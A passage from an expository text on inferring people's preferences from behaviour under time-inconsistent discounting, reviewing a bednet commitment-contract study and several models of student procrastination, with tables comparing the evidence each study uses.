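With ψ = 0.6, these come to 36%, 48% and 16%. The households' choices determined ψ, and ψ alone fixed all three shares. In this model, if 36% of households are consistent, 48% must be naive, regardless of the evidence.

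Mahajan and colleagues tested whether their model needed time-inconsistent households. They simulated a population with all three types and fitted a model that allowed only consistent ones. The estimated δ was far too low. When they fitted the same restricted model to the real households, δ was 0.01, as one would expect if many of them were present-biased, but misreported beliefs could also lower it.

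### What the commitment contract revealed

The model's estimates suggest that most buyers of the commitment contract were not sophisticated, which is evidence against the explanation that they bought it because they distrusted their later selves. Among households with no preference reversals in the survey, the model classes 8.6% of the commitment buyers and 8.1% of the other buyers as sophisticated. Naive households were more likely than sophisticated ones to choose the commitment contract.

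The commitment contract cost 203 rupees, the same as an ordinary net with two treatments (173 + 15 + 15). A household that already planned to have its net treated lost nothing by committing, and could pay for the treatments as part of the loan. If the contract had cost more, choosing it would have been better evidence of self-distrust. But hardly anyone might have chosen it then, since people will usually pay very little to restrict themselves.

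In Bai and co-workers' Punjab study, many people who chose a commitment contract failed to keep to it. On average, they expected their later β to be more than twice its real value. They underestimated their own bias, like the earlier agent whose real k was twice what it expected.

Mahajan and colleagues could also check their model against answers to questions about money. Before the sale, they asked people to choose between 10 rupees in one month and up to 16 rupees in four months, then between the same sums with both dates moved three months later. On these and similar questions about longer delays, a quarter of respondents made at least one hyperbolic reversal. In earlier work, the researchers had found that these reversals helped predict who had their nets treated. Yet in the fitted model, the share of time-consistent households is 35% among those who reversed and 36% among those who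 didn't. Either the questions about money barely measure the bias that affects decisions about nets, or the model classifies households badly.

### Students who put off their course credits

Psychologists have studied procrastination in more detail, because they can record progress throughout a task. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, followed psychology students who had to take part in seven hours of experiments during a 16-week semester. The students chose when to take part, and could earn a slightly higher grade by doing up to four extra hours. Among the 93 who did between 7 and 7.5 hours, procrastination correlated with how steeply they discounted future rewards.

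Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, looked at 173 students from the same course, including those who did more. They sorted the students' progress into eight patterns. Some finished early, some worked steadily, some worked at both ends of the semester, and others left nearly everything until the deadline. The researchers then simulated agents that delayed for three different reasons:

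| Reason for delay | Discounting per week | What would remove the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Credit arrives only at the end of the semester | 0.9 for everything | Giving the reward as soon as the work is done |
| Future effort looks smaller than it will feel | 0.5 for effort, 0.9 for rewards | A larger reward |
| A more interesting experiment may come up | None | Making all the experiments equally dull |

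The first agent plans to work late in the semester and sticks to that plan, because it values free time now more than the same free time later. The second agent plans at the start of the semester to begin two weeks later. When that week comes, it decides to wait another two weeks, and it keeps postponing until the deadline is close, much like the naive agent with nine days to do a task. The second agent discounts effort at one constant rate and rewards at another, and is inconsistent only because the two rates differ.

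The third agent is a patient student who waits for something better. Adding discounting makes the student work earlier, because a rare opportunity no longer seems worth the wait. An observer who assumed that steeper discounting always means more delay would wrongly infer from the early work that the student discounts little.

All three agents can leave most of the work until the end, so a last-minute pattern alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Chebolu and Dayan compared the shapes of the curves without fitting the models to individual students, so they don't identify each student's reason. The students' comments support more than one explanation. Some said they signed up for studies they found interesting, and some said the consequences of finishing were too far away to motivate them.

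An earlier deadline would help the second student start sooner, but it would make the third student miss the studies worth waiting for.

### Whether discounting is enough

A later study, *Now or later*, fitted a model to the students' progress over the semester. It found that discounting, the cost of effort and efficacy (how likely an attempt at work is to succeed) were all important in explaining the delays. The study also has the best independent check of any described here. The discount factors inferred from when students worked correlated with their choices about money and their answers to questionnaires on impulsivity and procrastination.

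Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, developed a model using brain scans of people choosing between earlier and later options. They then used it to predict whether people would put off an effortful task until the next day, and how long they would take to send back administrative forms from home. The forms are a demanding test of the model because nobody was watching and the task was as tedious as the ones people put off in ordinary life.

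People may sometimes delay because of how they plan rather than what they want. In *The Dynamic Nature of Procrastination*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave 611 people a week to complete an online reading task at their own pace. The researchers fitted two models to each person's progress. One computed the value of working now by calculating backwards from the end of the week, like the perfect planners in earlier sections. The other estimated that value by simulating how the rest of the week might go. The simulation model fitted much better.

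That is some evidence that people imagine their future work without solving for the best plan. Someone who imagines finishing easily on Friday may put off the work on Monday without discounting Friday at all. Ericson and Laibson similarly list limited memory and overconfidence about the effort required as alternatives to naivety about discounting. The published abstract doesn't report how many people each model fitted best, or whether a model with only discounting would have done as well.

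Other accounts differ more from the 2016 program. *The Timing of Suboptimality* attributes procrastination to uncertainty about how much time is left, and reports that people come close to the best strategy when they know. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting models cannot easily explain which tasks people avoid, why avoiding them feels bad, and when people finally start. Its agents can infer their own competence from their progress, so a task can change how they see themselves. Inference using a planner with only k, α and utilities for outcomes would probably attribute such avoidance to dislike of the work.

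### Checking the inferences against something else

The studies of real behavior are larger than the 2016 experiments, but they differ from them in more than size:

| Study | Whose behavior | Length of record | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, three-walk example | One fictional diner | Three walks | Judgments of 50 strangers |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 566 households | Up to three decisions each | Money choices, commitment contract |
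| Chebolu and Dayan | 173 students | One semester | Some students' stated reasons |
| *Now or later* | Students in the same course | One semester | Money choices, questionnaires |
| Zhang and colleagues | 611 readers | One week | None reported |

Mahajan and colleagues have at most three decisions per household, so they can estimate how common each type is but can't say much about any one household. If a household with no reversals bought a net on the ordinary contract, their model gives it a 68% chance of being consistent, 24% of being naive and 8% of being sophisticated. The estimates of how common each type is may be enough to set the price of nets in a district, but an assistant for Fred would have to know which type he is.

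The researchers also fixed different quantities in their models. In the three-walk example, the restaurants' utilities were the main unknowns. Mahajan and colleagues set the cost of malaria at the median cost of an episode and estimated how the appeal of nets varied between households. Chebolu and Dayan chose the rewards and effort costs themselves, so their simulations show which preferences could produce a pattern, and several different preferences could produce the same one.

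The outside evidence in these studies is nearly all about discounting. A student's choices between sums of money can confirm that the student is impatient, but not how much the student values a higher grade or dislikes taking part in experiments. To learn about those utilities, researchers could ask students at the end of the semester whether they wished they had started earlier. The answers would help to separate three students whose records look the same. The student who planned to work late and the one who was waiting for interesting studies might each say no, while the one who had meant to start in the third week would be more likely to say yes.
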